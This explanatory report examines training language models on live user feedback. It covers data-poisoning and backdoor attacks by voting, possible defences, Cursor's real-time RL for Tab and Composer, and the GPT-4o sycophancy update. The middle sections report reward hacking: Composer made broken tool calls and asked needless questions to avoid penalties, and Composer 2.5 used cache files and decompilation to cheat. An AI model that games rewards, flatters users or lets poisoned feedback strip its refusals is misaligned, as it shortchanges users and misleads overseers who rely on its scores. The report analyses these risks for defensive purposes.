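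The attack depends on how many poisoned examples reach training. If the developer trains on a random million of its billion interactions, an attacker who casts 200 votes can expect 0.2 of them to be included. Getting 200 into training would take 200,000 votes, or 0.02% of all interactions. Random sampling therefore makes the attacker's share of all interactions matter again, even if only the number of poisoned examples matters once training begins.

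The number of poisoned examples required also depends on the developer's settings. When Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, lowering the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number needed from 20 to 90. Poisoned examples placed at the start of fine-tuning had lost most of their effect by the end, and training on 100,000 clean examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Continued training may therefore remove the effect of old poisoned feedback, though an attacker can restore it by continuing to vote.

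*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds preference pairs may need a large number of them to corrupt RLHF training on a fixed dataset. The proof does not contradict the experiments, because it leaves open the possibility that attacks on particular targets need only a few pairs.

### Filters, limits and audits

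The simulated developer in *LLM Hypnosis* trained on every vote it received. A real developer could discard feedback on prompts that dictate the possible answers, because ordinary users rarely need such prompts. The attacker could then reword the prompts, and Hillel and colleagues found that mixing several wordings worked as well as using one, or slightly better. But they had no filter to evade, so their experiment can't show how much having to reword the prompts would hinder an attacker.

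Limiting the number of votes used from each account would help against a lone attacker. With a limit of five, 200 poisoned examples would require 40 accounts. That is a small obstacle for an organised group, but the developer could also try to detect coordination among the accounts.

Looking for odd text is less promising. Wu and colleagues tested two common filters on their supervised training data, one that flags unusual wording and one that flags answers to which the model assigns low probability. When limited to 5% false alarms, the wording filter caught 2.8% of the poison in one task and none in the other two. The poisoned examples looked more ordinary than the clean ones by both measures.

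Some training methods learn from users' follow-up messages instead of from votes. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes one that copes well with irrelevant replies, but the paper acknowledges that the method can't by itself tell honest signals from hostile ones.

Averaging over many users protects popular topics better than obscure ones. If thousands of people rate answers about the central bank, 200 hostile votes are a small minority. But nobody else asks about an animal the attacker invented, so the attacker casts every vote on it. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) proves, for a simplified learning problem, that a learner cannot recover through feedback alone when most of its evaluators are hostile in certain contexts. It also needs outside checks on the truth, and with enough of them it can work out whom to trust in which context.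 A developer could have experts review a sample of upvoted answers, or require the model to pass tests on the affected topic before release.

Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest keeping the reward model's data separate from the data used to fine-tune the language model. In their tests, a clean reward model ranking a poisoned model's answers rarely picked those with the mentions the attacker wanted, unless most of the answers contained them. A developer could similarly train its main reward model on judgements from trusted staff and give user votes only a small weight. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which added a reward based on users' votes, shows that this weight must be chosen carefully.

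### Votes against refusals

*LLM Hypnosis* does not test harmful requests, so it does not show that votes can remove a model's refusals. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning attack did produce harmful answers, but the attacker wrote the harmful answers used in training, and the training data paired each one with a refusal so that the model would keep refusing when the trigger was absent. The voting attack came closest to eroding safety when it led the model to write insecure code, which made its normal output more dangerous.

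Poisoned feedback might also weaken refusals. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the code attack succeeded because the model already knew how to write insecure code and only had to learn to prefer it, whereas the fictional animal required new knowledge. A safety-trained model usually retains the ability to answer harmful requests, as the ten-example attacks of 2023 demonstrated.

The attacker would first have to obtain harmful answers to upvote. If the model complied with 1% of harmful requests, collecting 200 such answers would take about 20,000 attempts, and an ordinary moderation filter could flag many of them. A jailbreak would reduce the number of attempts, but the upvoted answers would then be responses to jailbreak prompts, and the model might learn to comply only with such prompts.

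Downvoting refusals would be easier, because the model produces plenty of them. Under KTO, a downvote makes that refusal less probable but doesn't determine what replaces it, which could be a harmful answer or a reworded refusal. Hillel and colleagues combined upvotes for false answers with downvotes for true ones, so their experiments didn't isolate the effect of downvotes. The developer couldn't treat every downvoted refusal as an attack, since honest users also object when a model refuses something harmless. Honest feedback can mislead training in other ways too. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports that, among small models that learned each night from user reactions, those whose lessons included more failed attempts ended up worse.

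*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment on refusals, though its models learned from text the attacker wrote rather than from votes. It studied chat services that update a small add-on to the model after each user message and discard it when the session ends. Four open models received a series of increasingly harmful messages, with and without the updates. The updates raised the rate of harmful answers to the final request by 13 percentage points on average. So a user can weaken refusals through an ordinary chat window if the service learns from that user's messages immediately and without checks. However, the change affected only the attacker's own session, and screening incoming messages flagged every attack before its final request.

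A developer that trains on votes between releases has more time to check them. It also has more ways to protect refusals than to protect facts. It can leave conversations about harmful requests out of the vote data, teach refusals from its own examples, and test each new model on a fixed set of harmful requests. That test would reveal a broad loss of refusals but might miss a loss confined to one unusual topic, on which few honest users would be voting.

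## Cursor's Composer, retrained from live use

Hillel and colleagues simulated a developer that trains its model on users' feedback. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains a real product this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company updates Composer, its own programming model, as often as every five hours. Composer is an agent that reads and edits a programmer's files, runs commands and answers questions. Users influence the training data through their behaviour, and Cursor controls the rest of the pipeline.

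Most of Composer's training doesn't involve users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the main training stage for the version after Composer 1.5 as reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated sessions. A company can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but simulating the person who directs and judges the work is much harder. Jackson and colleagues trained on live use to avoid the errors that simulated users would introduce.

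### One five-hour cycle

Cursor's editor records how people respond to Composer's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, turns the responses into rewards, and uses the rewards to update all of the model's weights. It then tests the updated model, including on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If there is no significant regression, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting again. The updates reach people who use Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

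Cursor works this fast because each reward is for an answer from the model version in use at the time, and that answer becomes weaker evidence about how to improve the model once the weights change. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on old answers would be harder and could reinforce a behaviour past the point where it helps. The rewards are also noisy, so each update needs a large batch.

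To measure the effect on Composer 1.5, Cursor ran A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users. It reported three changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stayed in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The first two gains are modest and hard to interpret precisely, because Cursor gives no starting rates or margins of error and doesn't say whether the percentages are relative. If 80% of edits had survived before, a relative rise of 2.28% would raise that to 81.8%. Both measures are probably close to what Cursor rewards in training, so the gains mainly show that the training achieved its objective.

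### The earlier Tab model

Cursor first used live training on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next action and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

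Jain explains the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if the chance p that the user will accept it is at least 25%. Cursor can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. Cursor doesn't need a separate model to estimate p. Training moves the weights in the direction

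average of R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

where s is the state of the user's code, a is what Tab did, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that Tab would do it. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. Accepted suggestions become more probable and rejected ones less so. The real reward also takes into account the length of a suggestion and whether Tab can go on to make others elsewhere in the code.

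The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out unwanted suggestions, which was the aim.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Tab was supposed to avoid negative rewards by staying silent when it was likely to be wrong. Composer's reward unintentionally left similar ways to avoid penalties, and the model learned to use them during training. This is reward hacking, which means gaining reward or avoiding a penalty without doing the task.

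The first way Composer learned to avoid penalties was to make broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success gets a reward of 1, failure gets −1, and the model succeeds at some kind of task 20% of the time. Its average reward for trying is −0.6. A discarded example adds nothing to the update, just as if its reward were 0. Training therefore makes real attempts less likely, and some of the lost probability goes to broken calls, even though they are never rewarded.

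Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls as negative examples. In the invented case, a broken call would then earn −1, and trying would again be better. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they found the problem.

The second way Composer avoided losing reward was by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a reply without an edit couldn't lose reward for bad code, and the model increasingly asked questions when an edit was risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, so it couldn't simply penalise them. But because of a quirk in the reward function, asking never became a worse option than editing, however often the model did it. The editing rate would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the rate.

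The share of edits that users keep would be a poor warning of this fault. If a model avoids risky edits, people are more likely to keep the safe ones it still makes, so the share could rise while the model did less of the work. Cursor doesn't say whether it ran its A/B tests before or after the fix, so this could explain the Composer 1.5 result. The fall in dissatisfied messages is some evidence against that explanation, since needless questions would presumably annoy people.

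Both behaviours arose from flaws in Cursor's own reward, with no attacker involved. Because the training data comes from released versions, users almost certainly encountered both behaviours before Cursor corrected them. Cursor says it caught the second through monitoring, not through the tests each version must pass before release.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users object when their work isn't done, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation scores higher. This is only partly convincing. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the next version also found ways to cheat in simulated training. It recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file on one task and decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface on another. Monitoring tools caught both without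 help from users. Programmers are also better at noticing a missing edit than a security hole, and Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, before most such holes would be discovered.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o also began with a faulty reward, although it was an ordinary release and not part of a continuous loop. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It typically tests many small changes separately and then combines them. This update combined a reward based on users' votes with changes involving memory and fresher data, and OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial alone.

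An added reward for users' votes can outweigh the main reward. Suppose a candid answer earns 0.8 from the main reward and 0.5 from votes, while a flattering one earns 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of votes | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

In the second row, the main reward is still higher for the candid answer, but it no longer determines which answer training reinforces. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

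In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Users can vote for an answer they enjoy right away, but any harm from bad advice comes later. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, went further and said that using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

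At OpenAI, the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but OpenAI had not explicitly told hands-on testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

The A/B test was the weakest check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that the new reward used. A model trained to win those votes will tend to do well on a test that counts them, so the good result added little independent evidence. The expert testers' doubts were more independent, but OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test.

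Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI saw from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, which reduced much of the harm, and then spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable. The rollout had begun on 24 April, so some users could have had the faulty model for up to five days. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

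OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative. It also proposed an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

A rollback suited this case because one identifiable release introduced the fault. With Composer, Cursor changed the reward instead. Composer's editing rate had fallen over time as Cursor kept updating the model, so it would have been less obvious which version to restore.

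### Weight updates from deployment in late 2026

Cursor's practice is still unusual. Jain wrote in September 2025 that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data, and released a new model only every few months. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, published in January 2026, reports that a frontier model's weights stay fixed after deployment. When Anthropic's Claude seems to remember a user, it is using notes stored in a separate database.

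| Practice | Change to the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stored notes | None | Claude's memory of past chats |
| Long context | None | Gemini 1.5 Pro, with room for about 25 novels |
| Live-use data in the next release | Once per release | GPT-4o in April 2025, Grok 4.5 |
| Real-time training | Every few hours | Tab, Composer 1.5 |

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a 2026 essay, explains why developers might not need the last row. If a model could hold six months of work experience in its context, it could learn a job without changing its weights. But the essay argues that this wastes the most valuable data, because what a model learns in one session never improves it for anyone else.

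Frontier developers do train models on data from live use, but the updates mostly come with named releases. Grok 4.5, which SpaceX's AI division released in July 2026, was trained on trillions of tokens of programmers' interactions supplied by Cursor, according to *Model Drop*. SpaceX then bought Cursor, which announced the deal on 14 August (Cursor, 2026). Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported that SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November. A frontier developer now owns the clearest example of live training. This doesn't show that its Grok models are trained the same way, and Cursor's announcement of Composer 2.5 doesn't mention live training.

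The strongest claims about a frontier model concern Grok 4.20, which was in public testing in early 2026. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026) reports that Elon Musk confirmed weekly upgrades, and AIgazine describes a weekly cycle of collecting feedback, learning from it and running A/B tests. Neither report establishes whether the upgrades changed the model's weights or only its prompts or surrounding software.

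More models may be retrained from live use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. On 27 October 2026 Google Research published a method in which a model periodically stops taking input, moves what it has recently learned into long-term weights and rehearses on examples it generates itself. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats this as research that Google might later build into a product.

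### Refusals between updates

Neither Cursor nor OpenAI appears to have published refusal rates across successive updates of the same model. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* discusses safeguards and sycophancy, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* points to a similar card with safeguard tests, but each card covers a single named release. After a week, a model updated every five hours would be more than 30 versions past the one its card describes.

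Besides CursorBench, Cursor lists tests of how Composer 2 handles ambiguous requests, follows instructions, avoids editing when the user only asked a question, writes good code and copes with interruptions. None of them tests refusals. On Terminal-Bench, a public programming benchmark, Cursor gave a score of zero to the five tasks that OpenAI's safety filters refused for GPT-5.4 and the three they refused for GPT-5.3 Codex. Counting refusals as failures is reasonable when measuring programming skill, but a developer that used only such tests to decide whether to release a model couldn't detect a loss of refusals and might even favour a model that refuses less.

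Live rewards could push in the same direction. If Composer refused to write malware, the user would probably send an annoyed reply, and there would be no edit to keep. If it complied, the user might well keep the code. Unless Cursor excludes such conversations or rewards refusals separately, training would favor compliance over refusal, even if nobody was trying to manipulate the training. The effect may be tiny, because such requests are presumably rare. Cursor also used a KL penalty in Composer 2's simulated training, which would limit drift if live training includes one too.

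Small losses would be hard to detect one update at a time. For a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests, a test with 1,000 requests has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so it couldn't reliably detect a drop of 0.1 points. At one update every five hours, 34 such drops in a week would add up to 3.4 points. A model trained on live use therefore especially needs a check that holds every update to the same fixed standard.

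Laboratory studies of successive rounds don't show how fast this would happen. In the SafeAnchor experiment, each round made about 940 updates to the weights, while one of Cursor's cycles seems closer to a single update with a very large batch. At five hours per cycle, 940 cycles would take more than six months.

Cursor may not keep one model in service that long. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 came out about two months apart, and both start from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Any changes live training made to Composer 1.5's weights therefore didn't pass directly to its successors. Starting afresh limits accumulated drift to the life of one version, whether or not Cursor intended it as a precaution. But it wouldn't correct a reward that penalises refusals, so the next version would start refusing less as soon as live training resumed.
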